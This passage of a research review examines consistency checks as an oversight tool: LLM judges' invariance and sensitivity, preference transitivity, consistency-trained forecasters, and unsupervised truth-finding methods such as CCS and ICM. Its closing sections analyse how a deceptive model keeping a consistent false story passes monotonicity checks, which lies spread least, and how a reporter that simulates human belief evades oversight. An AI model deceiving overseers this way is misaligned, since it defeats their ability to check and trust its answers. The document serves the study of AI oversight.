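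They had decided in advance to drop any type of edit with agreement below 75%, and two types of control edit fell below that threshold. The worst, at 40%, added a more precise description, such as changing "aerosols" to "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". One annotator usually thought this changed how much the sentence claimed, and the other two almost never did. If people can't agree on which way a score should move, an overseer can't test whether it moved the right way.

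An earlier version of the study kept an edit only if the checking model agreed that it widened the claim. The model rejected all 12 of the strength edits, each time noting the change but judging that it didn't matter. Filtering with that model would have removed the edits that judges tend to miss. SANE runs the same risk because it relies on GPT-5.2 to decide which tests are valid, so any change that GPT-5.2 overlooks drops out of the test set.

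The seven judges were mostly small or cheap models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout. Each graded the sentences, and the researchers turned its grades into verdicts with a cutoff chosen so that at least 90% of control edits left the verdict unchanged. They then calculated two figures:

- **Invariance (S):** the share of control edits that left the verdict unchanged, which averaged 0.945.
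- **Sensitivity (R):** the share of stretching edits that changed the verdict, which averaged 0.319.

About two-thirds of the human-confirmed stretches did not change the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive judge, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout was the least, at 0.093. Some judges may have lowered their grade without crossing the cutoff, so they may have noticed more stretches than these figures count. Sensitivity also includes changes in either direction, so it doesn't show how often a judge rated a stretched claim as *better* supported, which would violate the monotonicity constraint.

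| Edit | Kind | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Removing the conditions of the observation | Strength | 37.9% |
| Turning one observation into a general truth | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Adding a word such as "substantially" | Strength | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge such as "may" | Strength | 21.0% |

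Average sensitivity was 0.383 for scope edits and 0.262 for strength edits. Chen and colleagues had predicted a gap of 0.33, but it was 0.121. All seven judges were more sensitive to scope edits, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.003. Resampling the sentences gave average gaps from 0.05 to 0.19.

The division into scope and strength doesn't fully explain the results, because judges noticed missing conditions more often than two of the four scope edits. It also isn't enough to say that deleted words are harder to spot than added ones, because judges tended to overlook the added word "substantially" too. The paper's abstract says that asking a model to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite directions, but the body lists that experiment as not yet done.

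### The judge that always gives the same score

Chen and colleagues prove that a judge's invariance and sensitivity are independent, meaning that neither limits the other. Invariance depends only on the judge's verdicts after harmless edits, and sensitivity only on its verdicts after edits that change the claim. For any two numbers s and r between 0 and 1, a judge could keep its verdict with probability s after each harmless edit and change it with probability r after each edit that changes the claim. Its invariance would be s and its sensitivity r, so every combination is possible.

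The proof concerns possible judges, but *MAWILE* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing judges, found that the two qualities don't always go together in real ones either. More accurate judges were often better at detecting real drops in quality, but not necessarily at ignoring irrelevant changes.

The extreme case is a judge that gives every text 3 out of 5, which has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. It passes every weak directional test, because these tests only require that a score not rise or not fall, and its score never changes. It passes SANE's toxicity test and both the concision and coverage tests, even though those two point in opposite directions. Averaging invariance and sensitivity gives this judge 0.5, the same as a judge that changes its verdict after every edit, so an overseer needs to see both figures.

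An overseer can catch a judge that always gives the same score by requiring the score to change by some minimum amount. But entailment doesn't justify that requirement, because a claim can be just as probable as one it entails. For example, a reliable textbook on the physics of water supports "all pure water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea-level pressure" about as well as it supports the same claim about one particular sample, so a judge that gives both the same score is right. The strict test is fair only when someone has confirmed that the evidence doesn't justify the stronger claim, as the three annotators did. The weak test needs only the entailment, so it takes much less work but catches fewer errors.

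A safeguard that takes less work is to check that the judge's scores vary across texts that plainly differ in quality. SANE's dynamic range requirement should help, if it requires a judge to use a good part of its scale. But a judge that scored texts only by length would also give varied scores, and it would still miss a deleted "may".

### Preferences that go in circles

Many judges compare two answers instead of scoring them one at a time. Their preferences should be transitive, so a judge that prefers answer A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Any judge that gives each answer a single score and prefers the higher one satisfies this automatically. Unlike a directional test, this check doesn't require the overseer to know which answer is better.

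Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 models as judges on 650 questions with six answers each. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy set, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard set. Each judge compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. The researchers measured how often swapping the order led to an inconsistent verdict. They also calculated the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

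| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, easy / hard | Verdicts to change out of 30, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% / 25.0% | 1.1 / 4.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% / 43.6% | 2.2 / 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% / 57.3% | 3.4 / 8.9 |
| People | 14.5% / 33.2% | 2.2 / 6.5 |

The human figures come from 20 graduate students and a sample of 50 questions. Different students judged the two orders of each pair, so the figures also include disagreement between students.

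Feng and colleagues point out that the number of verdicts that must change to make a judge consistent is a lower bound on its errors, because the correct ranking is consistent. Arbitrage profit is a similar lower bound on error for forecasts. On the hard set, even Gemini 2.5 Pro must have gotten at least four of 30 verdicts wrong on average.

Little of this comes from circular preferences. Each pair with an inconsistent verdict requires at least one change. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, 25% of the 15 pairs were inconsistent, which accounts for 3.75 of the 4.08 changes. The main problem was sensitivity to answer order. The calculation may hide some circular preferences, though, because it can resolve an inconsistent pair in whichever direction fits the ranking.

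A judge can also produce circular preferences by changing its criteria from one pair to the next. Suppose accuracy ranks three answers A, B, C, clarity ranks them B, C, A, and brevity ranks them C, A, B. A judge that picks one of these criteria at random for each comparison will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time, even though each criterion is consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found patterns in models' choices that random noise around a single ranking could not explain. In Feng and colleagues' tests, having a judge write down its criteria once per question and use them for every pair reduced inconsistent pairs by 16.1% and the number of verdicts that would have to change to make the ranking consistent by 11.0%.

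How much these failures matter depends on what overseers use the judge for. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that most inconsistency involves answers of nearly equal quality, where mistakes hardly affect a ranking. They had six small models rank school texts by readability and student essays by quality, and counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when they swapped the order of the pair. They found no cases where A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. The usual violation was that A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C, which is reasonable if only the largest difference is big enough to notice. On the readability task, Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict in only 22% of pairs when the order changed, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their final rankings matched the teachers' about equally well. Consistency on pairs that people had ranked far apart was a much better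 guide to accuracy than overall consistency.

Other tests have found true circles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 on long answers. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), the rates on summaries were 0.8% to 4.1% overall, but a small share of the documents accounted for most of the violations. An overseer can use such violations to find the documents on which a judge is least reliable.

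Brocai and Becker's argument is good for someone ranking 200 essays, since errors on close pairs tend to average out. It is less reassuring for the drug company's finance director, who may read a single summary of the evidence on a compound. If the summary is written to say that the compound "blocks" a receptor when the evidence shows only that it "may block" it, the two versions read almost the same, but the stronger wording could lead the director to make the wrong decision.

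## Training on consistency, and searching for truth by consistency alone

Most of these experiments tested models that had not been trained to be consistent. Among forecasters, the more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, but training for consistency would not necessarily improve forecasts, because a model's answers can become more consistent without the model learning anything about the world. For instance, moving all its probabilities closer together makes every violation of the monotonicity constraint smaller.

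### Correcting forecasts by betting against them

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that corrects a model's forecasts without retraining it. Given a question, the program writes a related one, such as its negation, and gets the model's probability for each. It then finds the consistent prices that the bettor in their arbitrage measure would move the market to, and returns the new price for the original question as the corrected forecast. If the model gives a question 0.5 and a paraphrase of it 0.6, the corrected forecast is about 0.55.

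This doesn't guarantee consistency, because the program corrects the paraphrase separately, against a paraphrase of the paraphrase. If the second paraphrase gets 0.7, the two corrected forecasts are 0.55 and 0.65, still 0.1 apart. The researchers therefore repeated the correction, up to four times. They tried only three of their ten rules, because applying all ten takes 49 model calls per question, and going four levels deep would cost about $2,500 per question even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini.

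The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini's forecasts on news questions failed each check, before correction and after four rounds of correction. Each column heading gives the rule the program used to correct the forecasts.

| Check | Uncorrected | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% | 9% | 44% | 6% | 53% |
| Paraphrase | 27% | 17% | 3% | 2% | 18% |
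| Expected evidence | 27% | 25% | 28% | 21% | 20% |
| Entailment | 10% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| And | 20% | 65% | 12% | 39% | 5% |
| But | 75% | 91% | 79% | 97% | 68% |
| Conditional | 88% | 96% | 95% | 98% | 87% |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Every version became more consistent on the rule it used, but Paleka and colleagues conclude that neither consistency on the other rules nor accuracy improved reliably. Two versions became more accurate and two became less so. Entailment failures fell in all four, although none used the entailment rule. An overseer who looked only at entailment would have chosen the version that used both negation and paraphrase, which had the worst Brier score of the five.

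The negation rule may do harm because the model answers negated questions less accurately. The correction gives the model's answer to "not X" as much weight as its answer to X. If the model correctly gives "X and Y" 0.2 but gives its negation 0.4 instead of 0.8, the corrected forecast for "X and Y" rises to 0.38. Such errors could explain why failures on the "and" rule tripled. Yuan and colleagues report that the Brier score of GPT-5.1, a later model, worsened from 0.152 on one set of questions to 0.176 on their negations, although both concern the same events.

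Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on a consistency measure could "Goodhart" it, improving its score without improving what the score is supposed to indicate. One remedy they suggest is to train a second model to keep writing new checks that the first is likely to fail.

### Training a model to reconcile related forecasts

Yuan and colleagues trained a model on accuracy as well as consistency. GPT-5.1 with web search made the original forecasts. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a negation and a series of nested events, and for some questions it also wrote a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read each group of related questions (about seven on average), along with the forecasts and reasoning, and produced a new probability for each question.

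They trained this small model to minimise a loss with three roughly equal parts:

$$0.33 \times \text{Brier score} \;+\; 0.34 \times \text{squared change from the original forecasts} \;+\; 0.33 \times \text{inconsistency}$$

For a ladder, the inconsistency term is a hinge penalty equal to the average size of the violation between neighbouring rungs. It is zero whenever the answers are in order, so it does not correct wrong answers that obey the constraint. For negations and sets of alternatives, the term is the squared difference between the sum of the probabilities and 1. The researchers computed the Brier score only on the original questions, because they had no outcomes for the others.

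On 1,587 later questions, the Brier score fell by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and monotonicity violations fell by 82.5%. The researchers also tested simpler corrections and versions of their method with a part removed.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in monotonicity violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −82.5% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −53.5% |
| Projection onto the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
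| GPT-5.1, told the rules but not shown the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 in place of the small model | −5.8% | −2.2% |
| Full method without the inconsistency term | −9.7% | −37.4% |
| Full method without the reasoning | −2.7% | −79.4% |
| Full method with ten forecasts of one question, no related questions | −8.9% | −49.8% |

Projection makes the smallest change that satisfies all the rules. It is guaranteed to reduce only the total squared error over a group of questions. The Brier score in the table counts just the original question in each group, and it improved only slightly on average.

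The reasoning mattered because a model can't tell from two conflicting numbers alone which rests on better evidence. In Yuan and colleagues' election example, the reasoning behind one forecast might cover how the party chooses its candidate, while the reasoning behind the other might cover the economy and the polls. A model that reads both can use all the evidence for both questions. When the researchers withheld the reasoning, the trained model still removed most of the violations, but its forecasts improved only about as much as they did under projection.

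GPT-5.1's two results both suggest that accuracy and consistency can improve separately. When the researchers gave it the rules and the original numbers, and told it to use its judgment rather than just force the numbers to fit, its answers satisfied every rule but became less accurate. When it replaced the small model and could read the reasoning, its answers became more accurate but hardly more consistent.

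The inconsistency term did not improve accuracy. The version without it had a slightly better Brier score, but the difference was well within chance. The related questions weren't needed for accuracy either, since ten separate forecasts of the same question, with their reasoning, worked about as well. The full method's advantage over a plain average of ten forecasts could also be chance. The inconsistency term did remove far more violations, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

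The study used the same three kinds of rule in training and testing, although the test questions were new. It therefore doesn't show whether this training also makes conditional probabilities more consistent, which is the kind of consistency that Paleka and colleagues found most closely related to accuracy.

### Penalties that cover every rule at once

A model trained on a list of consistency rules can still break rules that aren't on the list. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalties that avoid this. They rest on representation theorems, which show that behaviour obeys certain rules if and only if some well-defined set of beliefs or goals could explain it. De Finetti's betting theorem is one of these, so a penalty equal to the arbitrage profit would cover entailment, negation and every other rule of probability for the claims in question.

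Because of this completeness, once the profit on a set of answers is zero, no further coherence test can find anything wrong with them. To learn more, the overseer has to ask new questions or bring in outside facts.

Andrews extends the idea to choices. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on apples and pears. When apples cost $1 and pears $2, it buys two apples and four pears. When the prices are reversed, it buys four apples and two pears. Each time it could have bought the other basket for $8, so it seems to prefer each basket to the other. Afriat's theorem (1967) implies that a fixed set of preferences can explain a model's purchases exactly when they contain no such cycle. A standard consistency index scores these two choices 0.8, because the contradiction disappears if a basket counts as rejected only when it cost less than 80% of the budget, so the penalty would be 0.2.

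A third penalty would test whether one set of beliefs and one set of preferences can together explain how a model bets. Andrews found no study that had applied this test to language models, and the paper reports no experiments. It cites a 2025 study in which Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions. The model's arbitrage violations fell, although the training did not target consistency. Yuan and colleagues' version without the inconsistency term also became more consistent. Training for accuracy thus seems to bring some consistency, but there is less evidence that training for consistency improves accuracy.

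Andrews accepts that a model with no violations could have any beliefs and any goals, and so wants the penalties to supplement other training. Andrews also recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, since answers in different roles need not agree. A model playing a committed believer in a flat earth could then incur no penalty. A separate worry is that consistency training might also make a deliberate deceiver more convincing.

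### Looking for truth in a model's internal activity

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used consistency to look for what a model represents as true, regardless of its output. They reasoned that if a model represents whether statements are true, that representation should follow the rules of logic, and that few of its other representations would. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), searches the model's internal activations for something that follows these rules, and needs no human labels.

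CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's internal activity on each text and subtracts the average for all the texts that end the same way, so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves matter less. A probe then turns the activity into a probability that the text is true. Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text. The training procedure adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

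$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises violations of the negation rule. Answering 0.5 to everything would satisfy that rule, so the second term penalises a probe that gives both texts a substantial probability. Suppose the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2 for the question about cats. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)², or 0.01, and the second is 0.2², or 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Answering 0.5 to both would give a total of 0.25. To get a single answer, CCS averages 0.9 with 1 − 0.2, which gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85.

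Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. They caution that the unfamiliar prompt, rather than the wrong answers in it, may have caused the fall.

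The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". A probe that gave "Yes" 0.2 and "No" 0.9 would also have a loss of 0.05, even though those values imply that cats are not mammals. For their evaluation, the researchers chose whichever reading was more accurate, but they note that conjunctions could identify the correct reading without labels. This is possible because entailment, unlike negation, doesn't treat true and false symmetrically. "Cats and whales are mammals" entails "cats are mammals", so the monotonicity constraint allows 0.7 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Reversing the scale turns these into 0.3 and 0.1, which violates the constraint.

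### Other features that satisfy the same rules

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth is far from the only thing that satisfies the CCS loss. Take any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe give the "Yes" text h and the "No" text 1 − h. The loss is then

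$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0$$

because the first bracket cancels and one of h and 1 − h is always zero. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so this probe answers "Yes" with certainty. It would give the same answer to any other question with 14 letters, and its loss is lower than that of the probe that gave 0.9 and 0.2.

A second theorem concerns probes that are less than certain. Starting from any probe, one can reverse its answers on whichever questions one likes and end up with any desired pattern of yes and no at exactly the same loss. (The proof uses a slightly corrected loss that treats the two ends of the scale alike.)

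The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training will find them. A simple probe can detect a feature only if it stands out suitably in the model's activity, and the number of letters may not stand out that way. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see which features CCS finds in practice. Their main model was Chinchilla, a now-old model with 70 billion parameters.

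In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The CCS probe was supposed to learn whether each review was positive, but its accuracy at this fell to chance. In many runs, it instead identified the added word every time.

A more realistic version included a character's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, positive or negative. The probes learned Alice's opinion and did poorly at classifying the review itself. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may instead have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the proposed answer.

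That explanation doesn't fit another experiment, in which the model had to say what kind of thing a text described and Alice never stated an opinion about that text. In the worked examples, Alice answered wrongly when the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism, and correctly otherwise. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

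The logical rule may also have contributed little to CCS's successes. Burns and colleagues tested a standard statistical method that ignores the negation rule and looks for the direction in which the paired texts differ most. It was 70.1% accurate, only about one point below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that this method and CCS agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would. Both probably find the most prominent difference between the paired texts, which is sometimes truth.

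### Whether entailment would rule out the rivals

CCS uses only negation, so an obvious improvement is to add entailment. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) describes how to do this with a generalised loss that covers any set of logically related claims and measures how far the probe's answers are from the nearest coherent probabilities.

Checking entailments would rule out most probes that track arbitrary features. Suppose a probe labels claims true or false based on a randomly added word. For a pair in which A entails B, it will label A true and B false a quarter of the time. The chance that it makes no such error on 100 unrelated pairs is (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or about three in ten trillion. A probe that labels claims based on their number of letters would be no more likely to pass.

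It would do much less against a feature such as "what this speaker believes". Take three claims about the drug company's compound: that it blocks at least one receptor, at least two, and all three. There are eight ways to call these claims true or false, and entailment leaves four of them, one for each possible number of blocked receptors. If the compound blocks exactly one, the correct answers are "true, false, false". But a press officer who believes that it blocks all three and a critic who believes that it blocks none also have consistent beliefs. A set of true-or-false answers obeys every logical rule exactly when all of them would be right in some possible situation. The rules therefore can't exclude the press officer's answers, which would be right if the compound blocked all three receptors.

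Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to affect any method that adds further consistency rules. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a language model predict text on the internet. There may be very many such features, so it could be impractical to list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge.

Real people are less coherent than the press officer in the example, so entailment constraints can help detect a probe that reads people's beliefs instead of the truth. If a model accurately represents the beliefs of people who commit the conjunction fallacy, a probe that reads those beliefs will violate the constraint. But the model's own knowledge may be incoherent too. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* suggests that a model's beliefs come from a collection of rules of thumb that sometimes conflict. A search for the most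 coherent probe would then favour a simple doctrine that the model represents coherently over a complicated truth that it represents with errors.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, reported much better results with a method that relies only partly on logic. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) gives a set of statements true-or-false labels and uses a language model to score the whole set. The model is a pretrained one, meaning that it has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. The score is

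$$U = \alpha \times (\text{mutual predictability}) - (\text{number of inconsistencies})$$

To compute mutual predictability, ICM hides one label, shows the model all the other labelled statements, and takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every label and adds up the results. A set of labels scores well if they seem to follow one idea that the model recognises. The weight α was initially 50.

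The logical rules are simple. For factual and mathematical questions, two different answers to the same question can't both be correct. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. Each rule is also an entailment, because if one answer is correct, the other is not.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, that hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of that. Suppose the model predicts each label with probability 0.9 when the labels favour honesty and correct code, 0.6 when they favour lying and hacking, and 0.95 when all four statements are labelled true. Using natural logarithms, the predictability terms are −21, −102 and −10. The all-true set contains two contradictory pairs, which the formula counts twice each, so its final score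 is −14, still better than the −21 for the labels favouring honesty and correct code.

Wen and colleagues found the same problem in practice, with many inconsistencies remaining when they relied on the score alone. Their search procedure therefore repairs contradictions as it goes:

1. Give eight randomly chosen statements random labels.
2. Pick a statement, preferring unlabelled ones that are logically related to those already labelled, and give it the label the model finds most probable.
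3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two statements and keep the one that scores best.
4. Keep the new set of labels if the score has gone up. If it has gone down, keep the new set only with some probability, which is smaller for larger drops and shrinks as the search goes on.
5. Return to step 2.

The search sometimes accepts a worse score so that it doesn't get stuck early, and it relabels old statements so that it can correct mistakes. On one benchmark, starting with eight wrong labels reduced the final accuracy only moderately.

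The researchers then trained Llama 3 models on the resulting labels. The table compares ICM's accuracy on new examples with that of CCS and of training on other labels. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Task | ICM | Labels from people or answer keys | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
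| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not tested |

The labels for the question about helpful replies came from crowd workers, one per example, and the labels for the other questions were the benchmark's reference answers. The blog task matters for oversight because people are bad at it. The five people the researchers recruited were right 60% of the time, so training on their judgments would have limited the model.

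Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, with a reward model trained on ICM's labels. A stronger reward model, used for Anthropic's commercial systems, scored the assistant about the same overall as one trained with high-quality human labels. The ICM-trained assistant scored higher than the other on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and code.

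Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability a more important part of ICM's score than the logical rules. Without the rules, ICM did moderately worse at identifying true answers, and when comparing replies for helpfulness, it almost always gave every statement the same label. The rules prevent that useless solution, and ICM otherwise chooses labels by how well they fit together according to the model.

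That sense can fail, as they showed with a task designed to be impossible. They decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and did not tell the model. ICM did no better than chance, because it can bring out only ideas that are already prominent in the model. This failure would be hard to notice without the right answers, because ICM would still produce a consistent set of labels, based on some other idea of what makes a good poem.

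Farquhar and colleagues' objection also applies here, since a particular speaker's beliefs may be as predictable as the truth. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) clarifies the problem by comparing mutual predictability with the probability of the whole set of labels, which is calculated by predicting each label only from those before it. The two scores nearly agree when the later labels add little information.

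The whole-set score and mutual predictability can disagree when a set of labels is coherent but improbable. Suppose the model gives a 99% chance that a list of labels follows the truth and a 1% chance that it follows the press officer's beliefs, which differ from the truth on every claim. With logarithms to base 2, the whole-set scores are about −0.01 and −6.6, so the true labels score higher. But mutual predictability is zero for both sets, because the model can identify the set from any one label and then infer the hidden label. Mutual predictability therefore doesn't reflect the model's judgment that the press officer is probably wrong.

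Using the whole-set score would help only a little with a long list. If the press officer's position is simple, for example that the company's drugs always work, the model might predict each further label with probability 0.97, compared with 0.95 for the true labels, which follow a more complicated pattern. Over 1,000 claims, that gives the press officer's labels an advantage of about 30, which outweighs the initial 6.6.

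Wen and colleagues' result on misconceptions is evidence that this doesn't always happen. Common beliefs are a coherent and familiar alternative to the truth, yet the 70-billion-parameter model's labels were mostly correct. The researchers couldn't rule out that the questions, which come from a public benchmark, were in the model's training data. Models trained on ICM's labels also did better than models trained on randomly corrupted labels with the same accuracy. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes probably fit that understanding too, and checking the labels against each other is unlikely to find them. Wen and colleagues still expect developers to need people to check that a model has understood a principle as intended.

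## What a deceiver with a consistent story can get past

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines an AI system as deceptive if it regularly produces false beliefs in people while pursuing some outcome other than the truth, whether or not it literally has beliefs or goals. Monotonicity checks can expose such a system only if its false answers conflict with one another, no matter how many checks an overseer runs.

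### Why a consistent falsehood passes

If a model takes all its answers from a single probability distribution, they will satisfy every monotonicity constraint, however many pairs of claims the overseer tests. This is true even if the distribution has nothing to do with the evidence, because the proof of the constraint assumes only that probabilities are never negative and that the probabilities of separate cases add up.

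The simplest such distribution puts all its weight on one possible world, a complete description of how things might be. The press officer who believed that the compound blocks all three receptors was describing one such world. A model whose answers matched that world would assign probability 1 to "blocks all three", "blocks receptor 2" and "blocks at least one". If the compound blocks only the first receptor, the first two answers are completely wrong, but the three are still consistent with each other.

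Adding other rules of probability doesn't help, because they hold for all distributions too. (Farquhar and colleagues' proof about contrast-consistent search relies on a similar gap.)

The false world must still be possible. No compound can block all three receptors but not the second, so a model whose judgments implied otherwise would fail the check. The proof shows only that a model that passes might still be keeping up a false story. It doesn't establish whether real models can do this.

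### How a lie spreads to other claims

Suppose an honest model would give the three claims probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, and a dishonest one exaggerates the first.

| Claim | Honest answers | Only the first raised | Smallest increases that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks all three | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Blocks receptor 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Blocks at least one | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Raising only the first answer creates two violations, one of 0.3 with the second claim and one of 0.2 with the third. If the model keeps its answer of 0.7, it can avoid them only by giving the other two claims at least 0.7 as well, so it has to give three false answers instead of one. In general, to stay consistent, a model that raises its answer for a claim must give at least that number to everything the claim entails.

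If a model lies by lowering the probability of one claim, it may also have to lower the probabilities of stronger claims to stay consistent. If it cut "blocks at least one" from 0.5 to 0.1, it would have to put the two stronger claims at 0.1 or less. Likewise, a model that denied that a drug had any effect on the heart would have to deny every particular effect, some of which a clinic could measure.

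Other lies don't force the model to change any of its other answers. Lowering "blocks all three" from 0.2 to 0.05 breaks no constraint in this chain, and neither does raising "blocks at least one" from 0.5 to 0.9. Monotonicity therefore makes it harder for a model to overstate a strong claim or understate a weak one, but does little against the opposite lies.

### What one checkable claim settles

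A lie that spreads may reach a checkable claim, one whose truth the overseer can settle without trusting the model. Testing whether the compound blocks all three receptors takes three experiments, but testing receptor 2 takes only one. Let C be a checkable claim, and suppose the overseer's evidence gives it probability c. If A entails C and C entails B, then on the same evidence

$$\Pr(A) \leq c \leq \Pr(B)$$

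The probability of the checkable claim is thus an upper bound for every claim that entails it and a lower bound for every claim it entails. If a laboratory finds that the compound does not block receptor 2, c is zero and "blocks all three" is false, however well the model's answers agreed with each other. If the test is imperfect and leaves a 0.1 chance that the compound blocks receptor 2, the probability that it blocks all three is at most 0.1.

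A positive result is less decisive, because it raises the ceiling to 1. But it still has consequences for the model's other answers. Since A entails C,

$$\Pr(A \mid C) = \frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(C)}$$

With the honest answers, the probability of "blocks all three" should rise to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 after a positive test on receptor 2. The dishonest model gave both claims 0.7, so its probability should rise to 0.7/0.7 = 1. This implies that a compound that blocks receptor 2 is certain to block all three, and tests of the other two receptors can refute that.

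A single negative result shows that "blocks all three" is false, but it doesn't show that the model lied. About 30% of claims that rightly get a probability of 0.7 will turn out false. Exaggeration shows up over many cases. Suppose the model gave 0.7 to the same claim about each of 20 unrelated compounds, and the honest figure was 0.4. About eight of the claims would be true. If 0.7 were right, eight or fewer would be true only about 0.5% of the time.

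A lie is harder to miss when it affects more of the claims an overseer can check. Suppose there are 100 such claims, but the overseer has the resources to test only 20, chosen at random after the model has answered. If the lie makes the model wrong about one of the 100, the overseer will miss it 80% of the time. If the lie makes the model wrong about ten, the overseer will miss all ten about 10% of the time.

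Some lies don't affect any claim the overseer can test. Suppose a compound blocks only the first of three receptors, and the overseer can test only that one. A model that answers every question as if the compound blocked all three will pass both the monotonicity checks and the laboratory test, because its story matches reality on everything the overseer can test. To rule out a false story, an overseer has to test one of its false claims.

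### Answering as a person would believe

A model could learn to describe such a world without anyone intending it to deceive. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show. Developers train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" using the predictor's calculations. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence.

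Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the AI's actions, and reports that. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows one, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

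People know what happened in the training cases, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If the labelers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistakes.

Consistency checks can't distinguish a reporter that says what it knows from one that says what a person would believe. Christiano and colleagues model the person as reasoning from a single joint probability distribution over the facts. A reporter that takes its answers from that distribution will satisfy every rule of probability. For example, it will say that the diamond is probably on the pedestal and at least as likely to be somewhere in the building.

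A reporter that accurately simulated real people, including their tendency to commit the conjunction fallacy, might fail some checks. But training it to pass could turn it into a simulator of more careful people, who would also believe the false picture.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved theorems about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. Their "evaluation simulator" instead gives the answer that the evaluator, human or machine, would consider most probable. For example, a model might be trained to judge whether code is correct, using an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model might learn to predict the engineer's verdict, which would be wrong for code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

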